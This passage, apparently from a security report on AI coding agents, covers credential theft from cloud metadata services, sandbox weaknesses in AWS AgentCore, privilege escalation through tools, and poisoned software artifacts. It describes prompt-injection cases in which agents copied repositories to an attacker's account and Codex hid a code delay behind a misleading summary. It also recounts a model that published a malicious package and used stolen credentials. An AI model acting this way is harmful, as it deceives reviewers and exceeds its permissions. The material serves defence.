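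The coding agent in the running example has a shell, so it can start any program, and a program on the machine can send both requests. AWS's standard programming libraries perform the exchange automatically because legitimate software needs it. Datadog reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware, which spreads through software packages, already looks for credentials in the metadata service.

A container is a packaged program with its own view of the files and network, and several containers can share one host machine. The hop limit can prevent even an attacker who runs code inside a container from getting the token. The security researcher Frichette explains that a packet from the host to a container on Docker's default network makes an extra hop, so with a limit of 1 the token never arrives.

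The hop limit doesn't protect a machine that still accepts IMDSv1, because it applies only to the reply that carries the token. It also blocks legitimate programs in containers, so operators often have to raise it. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, Amazon Linux 2023 requires IMDSv2 but sets the limit to 2 for this reason. Every container that can reach the service then gets credentials for the same role, even if the operator attached that role for only one of them.

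Enforcing IMDSv2 is therefore worthwhile for agents that read untrusted pages, but operators shouldn't count it as a defence against code on the machine.

### The equivalent service in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for hosting agents, generally available since October 2025. Its Runtime component runs the agent's program, Code Interpreter runs model-written code, and Browser gives the agent a web browser. Each session normally gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS deletes afterwards. The operator can attach a role, and a microVM metadata service (MMDS) supplies the role's credentials, much as EC2's metadata service does.

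AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain these credentials, whatever the machine's network mode. The network mode controls which outside systems the code can reach, but the metadata service is available inside the machine, so code without internet access can still get the credentials.

AWS published that warning after a report from Sonrai Security, a cloud security company. In Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, a researcher tested Code Interpreter in sandbox mode, which AWS then described as having "complete isolation with no external network access". The sandbox could still use S3, AWS's storage service, under its role. The researcher concluded that the role's credentials had to be available inside the sandbox, and retrieved them. A text filter rejected code that referred openly to the metadata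 service, but was easy to bypass.

The researcher also used the credentials outside the sandbox to access AWS services that the sandbox couldn't contact. The sandbox had restricted the code's network connections but not its role's permissions. The theft may also be hard to trace, because AWS's logs attribute the later actions to the interpreter's role and by default don't record who ran code in the interpreter.

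AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for limiting the role's permissions. This reasonably describes the mechanism, since code that uses S3 under a role needs that role's credentials. But a customer who had read only about "complete isolation" could easily have given the code a more powerful role than they would give to code with internet access.

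### What Unit 42 found and AWS changed

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported two further problems to AWS on 17 November 2025. AgentCore's metadata service answered requests that carried no token, as IMDSv1 does, and sandbox mode let code look up any public domain name. Such lookups reach a server that the domain's owner controls, and Unit 42 showed that an attacker could use them to send data out of the sandbox and instructions back in.

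The missing token mattered mainly for Runtime, which isn't meant to run strangers' code. An SSRF flaw in an agent's program there could have exposed the role's credentials directly. Code Interpreter is meant to run arbitrary code, and Unit 42 says the missing token wasn't a vulnerability there. The open lookups mattered more in Code Interpreter because an attacker could use them to send out stolen credentials. Unit 42 described how the two findings combine into a full path from the sandbox to an outside server.

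AWS made its main changes on 14 February 2026:

- Newly deployed agents accept only the version of the metadata service that requires a token (MMDSv2).
- Operators of older agents can turn off the version without tokens. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* documents the setting.
- Code Interpreter and Browser gained support for tokens but, for customers who were already using AgentCore, still accept requests without them by default.

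AWS also corrected its documentation, which now says that sandboxed code can use S3 and look up domain names. For complete isolation, AWS recommends running the interpreter in a private network that the customer controls, with a firewall that filters domain lookups.

It isn't clear how much of the lookup problem remains. Unit 42 published its findings on 7 April 2026, according to the security blog haitmg.pl, which later repeated the tests. The blog found that AWS had "heavily tightened" sandbox mode, but that a private network without the lookup firewall was still vulnerable. These results come from one practitioner, and AWS's release notes for the period don't mention a change to sandbox mode like the one the blog describes.

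The token requirement blocks the SSRF route into new agents, but it doesn't affect code inside the microVM. Since August 2026, AgentCore customers have also been able to run several agents on one EC2 instance, with weaker separation between them. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that any code on such an instance can read the credentials of every agent there, and that containers do not provide a security boundary between agents. An agent that reads untrusted web pages therefore shouldn't share an instance with one that has a more powerful role.

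### Removing, blocking or brokering credentials

If the metadata service gives credentials to any code on the machine that requests them, the operator has to restrict which credentials it returns or block the code from reaching the service.

The most reliable defence is to attach no role. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* notes that Code Interpreter and Browser can run without one, in which case the microVM has no role credentials to steal. An interpreter that only does calculations or draws charts doesn't need a role.

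An agent without a role can't read private storage or call other AWS services directly. In the running example, the company could copy the test data onto the machine before each session and then remove the role. An attacker could still steal that copy but couldn't use the role to read the rest of the bucket. AgentCore's Runtime and the managed harness built on it both require a role, so operators using them can only limit the role's permissions.

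AWS's *InstanceMetadataOptionsRequest* documents a setting that lets EC2 customers turn off the metadata service. This prevents both SSRF attacks and code on the machine, even code with administrator rights, from getting credentials through the service, because the setting is outside the machine. But legitimate software can't get temporary credentials from the service either, and startup programs can't read the machine's configuration from it. If an operator copies a long-lived key onto the machine to compensate, that is worse than leaving the service on, because an attacker can take the key and it won't expire.

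A local firewall rule is more selective because it can let the harness's account reach the service while blocking the account that runs the agent's tools. This requires separate accounts, and an attacker who gains administrator rights can remove the rule. The rule also breaks any tool that needs cloud access, such as a test that reads from the bucket.

A **broker** is a service outside the sandbox that holds the credentials and performs specific operations for the agent. In the running example, the agent would request a test file from the broker by name. The broker would check that the file was approved, read it from the bucket with its own credentials and return only the contents.

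Sonrai Security recommends this design for agents that use AWS in predictable ways. The developer writes a small function for each permitted operation, and the agent calls it through AgentCore's gateway. An attacker who controls the agent can still request those operations, but can't take the broker's credentials and use them elsewhere. The attacker's access through the broker therefore ends when the operator cuts the agent off, whereas a stolen credential might remain valid for some time and must be revoked separately.

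The broker has to control where a secret goes as well as who holds it. Browser Use, a browsing agent, failed to do this and entered hidden passwords at a destination the attacker had influenced. A broker that adds a credential to any request the agent writes has the same problem, but a function that reads files from one fixed bucket doesn't.

A service that hands credentials to the agent on request gives less protection than a true broker. AWS recommends managing access to outside services such as Slack and GitHub with AgentCore Identity, which keeps keys out of the agent's code and logs. But if the agent retrieves a working token, an attacker's code on the same machine may be able to take it too.

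Brokers make open-ended work harder because a coding agent often needs an operation that nobody anticipated, and a developer must write and review a new function for each one. Existing command-line tools that expect credentials on the machine may also stop working. An operator who keeps a broad role on the machine to avoid these problems loses most of the broker's benefit, because an attacker can bypass the broker and request the role's credentials from the metadata service.

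A broker suits the agent in the running example because the agent's cloud access is narrow. The company could also have the broker publish the library, so that the agent never holds the package registry's password. The broker would still publish a version that an attacker had altered, unless something checked the code first.

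## What an attacker can reach with the agent's identity

An attacker can move laterally through an agent by stealing a credential and using it elsewhere, or by making the agent misuse its own permissions. A broker prevents the first by stopping the attacker from copying the coding agent's credentials, but it doesn't prevent the second.

Misuse in place is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with more permissions than they have into using its legitimate permissions for them. Prompt injection can trick an agent in this way. The cloud service receives a valid request from the right identity, so its permission checks don't stop the request.

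### Why protecting credentials isn't enough

Most stolen credentials work for anyone who presents them. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that static API keys and long-lived tokens don't prove who is using them. NIST recommends issuing agents' credentials dynamically, for one intended recipient and only for as long as necessary. Such credentials are less useful when stolen, but they do little to stop an attacker who is steering the agent, because the agent can keep requesting valid ones.

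| Defence | Effect on stolen credentials | Effect on misuse in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broker that holds the credentials | Keeps them out of the attacker's reach | Limits the attacker to the broker's operations |
| Data perimeter | Blocks their use from outside trusted networks | None if the agent is inside the perimeter |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits how long a copy works | None while the attacker controls the agent |
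| Approval of individual tool calls | None once the attacker has a copy | Can stop a harmful action |
| Narrow role | Limits what a copy can do | Limits what the agent can do |

Mandiant has carried out both kinds of attack in security tests. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which testers exploited an SSRF flaw in a chatbot's tool to recover an API key. The chatbot used that key to look up sensitive service tickets, so an attacker with the key could probably have read the tickets without the chatbot.

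Testers in a later exercise did not need a stolen credential. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, they targeted an internal AI assistant that managed code repositories and CI/CD pipelines, which automatically test and deploy code. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to that outside repository.

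The only credential handed over was the testers' own, so hiding the company's credentials from the assistant would not have prevented the theft. A rule limiting the assistant to approved domains didn't help either, because it allowed GitHub, where both the company and the testers had repositories. A tool that could push only to the company's own repositories would have stopped this attack. The published account doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that such an attack can work but not how often.

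### The coding agent with a narrow role and a broad one

In the running example, the machine's role can read one storage bucket of test data. An attacker who steals the role's credentials can download those files until the credentials expire. An attacker who only steers the model can have the agent read the same files and send them out through its web tool. The role gives neither attacker access to the company's other buckets, databases or stored passwords.

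AWS's example of a properly limited policy is slightly broader, because it allows both reading and writing in one bucket. With that policy, the attacker could also change the test data. A faulty version of the library might then pass its tests, and the altered files would remain in later sessions. The coding agent only needs to read the data, so the company can omit write permission.

Suppose the company moves the agent to AgentCore and accepts a broad default role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the default role from AgentCore's Starter Toolkit, which developers use to set up agents, can include full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and Secrets Manager secrets, and read access to every S3 bucket. Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's default role allowed any agent to read or poison the memory of any other agent in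 the account if the attacker knew that memory's identifier.

| Target | One-bucket role | Broad default role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | Read | Read |
| Other storage buckets | No access | Read |
| DynamoDB databases | No access | Read, change or delete |
| Passwords and keys in Secrets Manager | No access | Read, change or delete |
| Other agents' AgentCore memory | No access | Read or poison, with the identifier |
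| The library and its next release | Change through the agent's own tools | Change through the agent's own tools |

The stored secrets are probably the most serious addition. The role's credentials expire, but a copied database password or third-party API key may work until someone changes it. These secrets can also give access to systems outside AWS, where the role has no permissions. After a compromise, the company would therefore have to replace every secret the role could read, unless it could tell from its logs which ones the attacker had taken.

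An attacker who can write to other agents' memory could plant text in the memory of an agent that never visited the malicious page. Cleaning up the first agent wouldn't remove that text.

The last row is the same for both roles because the agent's ability to publish packages doesn't come from the cloud role. With the one-bucket role, a harmful change to the library could easily do more damage than stolen test data. An operator who checks only the cloud role would miss this risk.

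### Acting through a more powerful tool

An agent can sometimes reach more than its own role permits. Operators can attach a separate role to a custom code interpreter, and Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* found that anyone allowed to invoke the interpreter can in effect use that role by submitting code that performs any action it permits. The caller can be an agent or an ordinary user who contacts the interpreter directly.

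Suppose the coding agent's role can't read the customer database but can invoke a code interpreter whose role can. An attacker who controls the agent can have the interpreter run code that returns the customer records. This is privilege escalation, because the attacker gains permissions that the compromised identity did not have.

The same reasoning applies if one tool can invoke another. Let *P*(*a*) be the permissions that identity *a* holds directly, and let *T*(*a*) be the tools in which *a* can run code of its choice. Everything *a* can reach is then:

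*R*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) ∪ the union of *R*(*t*) for every tool *t* in *T*(*a*)

BeyondTrust found a similar route into AgentCore's Runtime and its managed harness. A single permission lets its holder run commands as the administrator inside an agent's microVM and read the credentials of the agent's role. The commands run alongside the agent and bypass the model and its guardrails. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission. The route works only on agents that use AWS identities to authenticate callers, not on those configured to require a different kind of login token.

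An attacker who targets an existing agent or tool can get only the role it already has. They can choose a more powerful role if they also have permission to create a new agent or tool and attach a role to it. BeyondTrust therefore recommends checking who can attach roles that AgentCore can use, and denying the command permission across the organisation except to approved identities.

AWS doesn't dispute the mechanism, and its documentation advises giving the role no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource have. In the notation above, if *P*(*t*) is contained in *P*(*a*) for every tool *t* that each identity *a* can invoke, then *R*(*a*) equals *P*(*a*) and an attacker gains nothing by going through a tool.

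The disagreement is mainly about how far the platform should enforce this rule. Sonrai wanted each interpreter to have its own policy listing who could invoke it, but AgentCore did not support this during its 2025 preview. The alternative was an organisation-wide policy, which an ordinary developer usually can't write. Sonrai acknowledges that roles on AWS's older computing services carry the same kind of risk. However, a "full access" policy that includes the command permission makes AWS's rule easy to break by accident.

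The rule is also hard to follow when several teams share a tool, because the tool's role can then include only permissions that every team already has. If one team can't read the sales data, the shared interpreter shouldn't be able to read it either, even if every other team needs it to. Separate interpreters for different teams would solve this, but there would be more roles to maintain.

A broker breaks AWS's rule on purpose, since it exists to do things for an agent that the agent can't do itself. This can still be safe because the agent chooses among a few fixed operations and can't submit code. The rule therefore makes most sense for tools that run whatever the caller sends them.

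### The theft of METR's model key

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lost a credential through an agent in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal EC2 machine and had put their dashboard on the internet behind a Google login. A flaw in the largely AI-written app silently disabled the login check, leaving the dashboard open to anyone for several days.

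The attacker asked an agent for the API key it used to call its model provider, and obtained the key. They also added an SSH key to the machine so they could return. Over about three weeks, they used the stolen API key to spend about $600,000 of model credits, which the provider had given METR for free.

In this real compromise of an agent, the broken login check gave the attacker the same access as the agent's legitimate user, so they didn't need to hide instructions in a web page. Once they had copied the API key, they no longer needed the agent, and shutting it down would not have stopped the spending.

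A broker could have kept the attacker from taking the key, but the attacker could still have sent requests to the model through the agent or over SSH. A spending cap would have limited the damage in either case, but METR couldn't set one on this kind of key at the time. METR also wasn't paying for the credits, so it didn't have a bill that would have revealed the usage. It was used to seeing heavy usage and strange errors from large evaluations, and not all users of its internal dashboard could see the requests that had hit a usage limit.

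The theft didn't spread much further because the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data or models. METR and its security consultants found no compromise beyond the one API key. Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on using its credentials on personal machines, started reviewing apps before researchers put them online, and added spending alerts where it could.

Model keys are valuable because thieves can resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case Google investigated in which an attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The METR attacker ran up costs averaging about $29,000 a day. At the faster rate, an alert read the next morning would come too late.

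### From a developer's token to AWS administrator

A group that Google calls UNC6426 took full control of a company's AWS environment in less than 72 hours, starting with one stolen developer token. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) reconstructs the attack, which followed the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a popular software package. When an employee opened a code editor, its Nx plugin updated itself and ran malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public repository.

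| What the attackers gained | How they gained it | What could have stopped them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's GitHub token | Malware in a package update | Blocking scripts that run during installation |
| A GitHub service account | Extracting secrets from the company's pipelines | A token limited to a few repositories |
| Temporary AWS credentials | AWS accepted the pipeline's identity as proof for a deployment role | Fewer permissions for that role |
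| AWS administrator rights | The deployment role could create a new, more powerful role | No permission to create roles |

The third step used OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service prove an identity to another. It allows a GitHub pipeline to get temporary AWS credentials without storing a permanent AWS key. The attackers didn't need to find a key because they controlled the service account and could make the pipeline request credentials for them. The company had also given the pipeline's role far too much access.

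With administrator rights, the attackers copied files from storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code repositories public. The company noticed three days after the initial compromise and removed the attackers quickly, but they had already done much of the damage.

Unlike the Mandiant test and the METR theft, this case mainly shows what attackers can reach through a chain of credentials. The malware used an AI tool already on the employee's machine to look for configuration files, but it was running on that machine and could have searched for them itself. The attackers didn't need an agent for any later step. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security company Socket's warning that any tool able to invoke an AI assistant inherits the assistant's reach. This matters more when the assistant can use services the malware has no credentials for.

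The chain is still relevant to agents because a coding agent on a developer's machine can often reach the same GitHub token. Mandiant (2026) describes a separate case in which an attacker hijacked a developer's active AI coding session at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, and the attacker then stole GitHub tokens and spread a worm across about 100 internal repositories.

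### Why misuse can look normal in the logs

An agent that misuses its permissions leaves much the same records as one doing its job. In the Mandiant test, a basic log would show the assistant copying repositories and pushing code to GitHub, both part of its normal work. To reveal the misuse, the log would also have to record which account received the code.

An attacker with code-level control can use an agent's credentials from the agent's own machine. This can be harder to detect than using stolen credentials elsewhere, where requests may come from an unfamiliar network address. Biometric Update describes an attacker who ran a credential-harvesting campaign from inside a victim's cloud infrastructure, so its requests came from legitimate addresses.

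AgentCore's default logs leave further gaps. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's main activity log, omits the calls that run code in any AgentCore component, not just Code Interpreter. BeyondTrust found that turning on these records reveals who made each call, when and from where, but not what they ran. Other logs cover some of the missing content:

| AgentCore component | Is the submitted command or code logged? |
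| --- | --- |
| Runtime and managed harness | Yes, by default, for commands sent directly to the microVM |
| Code Interpreter | Only if the operator turns on extra logging |
| Custom Browser | No, only general information about the session |

Code Interpreter's extra logs also include the code's output. If an attacker's code printed the role's credentials, anyone who could read the logs could use those credentials until they expired, so the operator should restrict who can read the logs.

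Google Cloud's security monitoring service raises an alert when an AI agent tries to fetch a service account token from the metadata server, which is one of the earlier steps in credential theft. A service account is Google's equivalent of a role. The alert has low severity by default. Google recommends looking for other alerts on the same agent at about the same time, since these may indicate an attack rather than a failure to follow best practices.

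The low rating makes sense for a single request, because ordinary software gets its credentials in the same way. But a security team that ignores all low-severity alerts could miss the only early sign of a theft. The alert is also less useful when the attacker misuses tools that already have access.

An attacker's traffic can blend in with an agent's normal traffic. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes a lab test in which the security company Darktrace used storage on Anthropic's Claude platform to send instructions to a coding agent on a compromised machine and collect its results. Darktrace also extracted a 1 GB file through the platform. All this traffic went to the same address that the agent normally contacts to use its model.

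The technique works only if the attacker has already compromised the machine and stolen the user's Claude credentials. It doesn't exploit a flaw in the platform, and Darktrace hasn't seen criminals use it. But the test shows that a model key can give access to more than the model. On this platform, a standard API key could access the storage used for instructions, while credentials from an OAuth login, in which the user signs in to authorise the agent, could not.

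Darktrace recommends checking whether the programs an agent starts and the data it sends match its usual behaviour. Mandiant suggests watching for sudden jumps in model usage and illogical sequences of tool calls, such as reading a database and then immediately contacting an outside service. Both signals produce false alarms. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that, with no attacker involved, got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

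These comparisons work best for an agent with a narrow job. The coding agent in the running example normally reads one bucket, so an attempt to list the company's secrets would stand out. AWS would refuse that request under the one-bucket role, and the refusal would be a warning sign, but under the broad default role the request would succeed and might look like any other.

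## Poisoned artifacts in software tools and pipelines

The coding agent in the running example publishes a library that other teams' builds install automatically. Even if the agent has a narrow role and no credentials to steal, an attacker who changes that library can run code on machines the agent can't reach.

A poisoned artifact is something an agent produces under an attacker's influence that harms the person, program or other agent that uses it. It doesn't have to contain malware, or even code.

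A poisoned artifact, such as a library, harms the people who install it. Persistence affects the same agent in a later session, for example through a line planted in its notes. One change to a library can do both, since the agent may read the altered code the next time it works on that library.

An agent that forgets to check a user's permissions writes the same vulnerable code as one that an attacker told to skip the check. A reviewer can't tell the two apart from the code and can fix both the same way. The cause still matters, because an attacker may have made other changes, may have picked places that the tests don't cover, and already knows how to exploit the flaw.

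### Dependencies, reports and build caches

A vulnerable dependency is poisoned if an attacker caused it to be installed. An agent that picks an old version of PyYAML because its training data is out of date has made a mistake. In the *Bad Memory* experiments, agents installed such a version because of a planted rule, so the resulting projects were poisoned.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes an automated trading project that gained a malicious package in February 2026 through a code change that Claude Opus reportedly co-wrote. The package was disguised as a validation tool, but it stole secrets and gave attackers access to funds. ReversingLabs, the security company that investigated, says attackers increasingly design packages that AI coding assistants are likely to choose. If that is how this package got in,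 the attacker influenced the agent's choice without giving it any instructions, but the project still counts as poisoned.

A misleading report contains no executable code, but it can cause harm by influencing a person's decision. For example, an attacker could get the coding agent to write that a new dependency has passed a security check, and a manager could approve the dependency on that basis. A malware scanner would find nothing wrong with the report.

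A build cache stores files from earlier builds so that later builds don't have to download or compile them again. People rarely look at its contents, but a later build may run them. A poisoned cache entry that only affects the agent's own next session is a form of persistence. If the pipeline that releases the library also uses it, the entry is a poisoned artifact.

Attackers can also poison software without using an agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that a tampered build of the Claude Code extension was available in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. It affected at most 5,000 users. The extension is part of an agent product, but no agent is known to have produced the tampered build, so this was a conventional supply-chain attack.

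### From the agent's edit to another team's machine

So far, the coding agent has published a new version whenever the tests passed. Suppose the company now adds the usual safeguards. The agent submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague must review and accept before the change joins the main code. A separate pipeline builds, signs and publishes the package. A malicious web page then leads the agent to remove a permission check from one of the library's functions.

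| Step | Check | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit | The harness applies its permission rules, and the tests run | The agent is doing what its user asked |
| Review | A colleague reads some or all of the changed lines | The summary describes the whole change |
| Build | The pipeline compiles the code and runs the tests again | Cached files and build tools are clean |
| Signing | The pipeline records which source and builder produced the package | The source is what the company wanted |
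| Publication | The registry confirms that the publisher has permission | Someone meant to release this version |
| Installation | The package manager confirms that the download is the published package | A genuine package is a safe one |

The tests may not catch the missing permission check at the first step. They pass if none of them covers it, and if one does, the agent can change that test in the same pull request, since editing tests is part of its job.

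Review is the only step where someone might ask whether the change should be made. Once the colleague accepts it, the altered code becomes the official source. Later steps check only that the package matches that source, so the altered package passes.

Version 12 of npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The Cisco attack on Claude Code relied on such a script. But the new default doesn't protect against the altered library function, which runs when another team's program calls it.

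### Why a sandbox doesn't contain the harm

Even if a sandbox prevents an agent from acting on outside systems, those systems can still be at risk if they run or trust files the agent writes. To rely on the sandbox to protect them, the operator would have to ensure that nothing outside uses the agent's output without checking it first. Few coding agents work under that condition, because people use them to produce code that will run elsewhere.

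*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports escapes from the sandboxes of four coding tools. Almost all of the escapes worked because trusted software outside the sandbox ran or relied on something the agent had written.

A sandbox is still useful because it stops the attacker from reaching other systems directly. The attack then has to pass through files, which the company can inspect before anything uses them.

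NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a harmful change left an isolated environment through a pull request. The company's security testers gave Codex a small program that depended on a malicious library, and turned off the agent's internet access. They asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote a file of project instructions, which Codex followed. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and submitted a pull request whose summary didn't mention the delay.

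The pull request therefore contained two poisoned artifacts, the code and the misleading summary. A reviewer who read the changed lines could have caught the delay, but one who relied on the summary would have missed it. NVIDIA reports one scenario and no success rate, so the test doesn't show how often such an attack works.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. The library could already run code during the build, so it could have edited the program's source directly. Codex helped the attacker hide the change, because an agent can fit a change to an unfamiliar project and write a plausible explanation for it. The change would also stay in the developer's source code after they removed the library.

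### A package that ran on 15 systems

A package on a public registry can reach strangers' machines quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, was supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration gave it access, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour.

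One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The package collected the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

No attacker was directing the model, so the incident shows only how far a published package can reach. This package's reach was narrower than the first report suggested. Anthropic later said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that were deliberately installing new packages in sandboxes, so there is no sign that an ordinary developer installed it. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the incident was closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by the model.

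The scanner illustrates the problem with relying on a sandbox. Its operator expected to run hostile code in the sandbox, yet the sandbox contained credentials that worked outside it.

### The Cline release

Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, was compromised in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline had set up a Claude-based agent to sort issues reported on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while reading it. An outsider could therefore use prompt injection to run code on the agent's temporary machine.

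The agent had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's source code. But its workflow shared a build cache with the workflow that released Cline's nightly versions, and the release workflow held the publishing credentials. Code that ran in the agent's workflow could poison the cache and thereby run in the release workflow.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he disclosed it publicly on 9 February. The company then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

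Apart from the version number, the only change in that version was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

In this attack path, the poisoned artifact is the cache entry. Someone published the released package with a stolen token, and no agent produced it. Rizwan explains how the flaw exposed the token but doesn't trace the theft, so the case confirms that the attack was possible and that someone misused the token, but not every step in between.

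The case also shows that checking only an agent's direct permissions is not enough. Cline's agent had read-only access to the code, which would have looked safe in a permissions review, but it could affect files that a more powerful workflow would run. Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

### What signatures and provenance prove

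Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what produced an artifact, and from which inputs. For a software package, it usually works like this:

1. The build platform calculates a hash of the finished package, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes.
2. It writes a statement that links the hash to the source code, the workflow and the builder.
3. It signs the statement with a cryptographic key.
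4. Before installation, the user's software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and compares the source and builder with the ones it expects.

These checks expose a package that someone swapped after the build. They also expose an impostor package with a similar name, because its author can't produce a record that points to the real project.

The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades how much users can rely on provenance records. Its provenance statements use the format of in-toto, a related framework in which a project's owner lists the steps of a software release and who may carry out each one. Each step leaves a signed record of the files that went in and came out, so comparing the records shows whether a file changed between steps.

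Neither framework can detect whether the agent's edit was malicious. In the running example, the company has authorised the agent to change the library, so the agent's signature on the edit is valid. The build platform then records the right source, workflow and builder. All these statements are true even though the package is missing its permission check.

An attacker can also get valid provenance without changing the source, by running code inside the build. SLSA (2026) explains how this happened in May 2026, when the attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud published 84 malicious package artifacts from a project called TanStack with records that looked exactly like the genuine ones. The difference between two SLSA levels explains why the records didn't help:

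| Level | What the build platform guarantees | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build L2 | The record comes from a hosted platform and names the real source | One build may influence another or reach the signing credentials |
| Build L3 | Builds also can't poison each other's caches or reach the signing key | The source itself may be malicious |

npm's built-in provenance meets SLSA Level 2, though some news reports wrongly said the malicious packages had Level 3. According to SLSA, a platform that met Level 3 would have stopped this attack. The isolation between builds that Level 3 requires would also have kept attackers from using the cache to get from Cline's issue-sorting agent to its release workflow.

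SLSA has a separate Source Track that records how a change entered the source code, including whether the project required a review and who took part. A company could refuse to install packages without such a record. An attacker who controls the agent would then have to get the change past a reviewer, so the protection depends on the quality of the review.

Users also have to check provenance records for them to be useful. Cline now publishes its npm packages with provenance, so a version uploaded with a stolen password or token would lack the record. Software that doesn't require provenance would install it anyway.

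### Human review under a heavier load

Review matters more when other checks cannot judge the source, but coding agents also give reviewers much more to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

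| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Pull requests per reviewer | Baseline | 2.0 times |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many went unreviewed by a human. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

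He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by noticeably more bug fixes. Someone could reasonably conclude that the company had been reviewing too much before.

That conclusion has some support for accidental bugs but is much weaker for deliberate attacks. Developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and an attacker tries to avoid causing problems they would notice. A missing permission check, for example, may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it. The results also come from one company that had embraced AI unusually strongly, so the shift elsewhere may be smaller.

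The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in AI research and development projects. Humans usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI use.

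Automated review is one way to cope with the volume, because the tools can read every line. NVIDIA recommends security agents that check AI-written pull requests before people see them. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with review volume. The interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, so the tools may not have caused the difficulty, but they hadn't removed it. AI reviewers are also exposed to prompt injection, because they read text that the attacker may have written.

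A company can use its reviewers' time better by requiring careful human review only for certain changes. In the running example, these could be new dependencies and changes to tests, build files and code that checks permissions. To avoid that review, the attacker would have to find a harmful change outside those areas. The reviewer should also work from the changed lines and treat the agent's summary as a claim to check, since the same attacker may have influenced both.

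### Reproducible builds and separate publishing rights

A build is reproducible if the same source and build instructions always give an identical package. Someone else can build the package on separate machines and compare the results. If an attacker tampered with the original build, for example through its cache, the results will differ. The second build needs a separate cache, because a shared one could introduce the same tampering into both packages.

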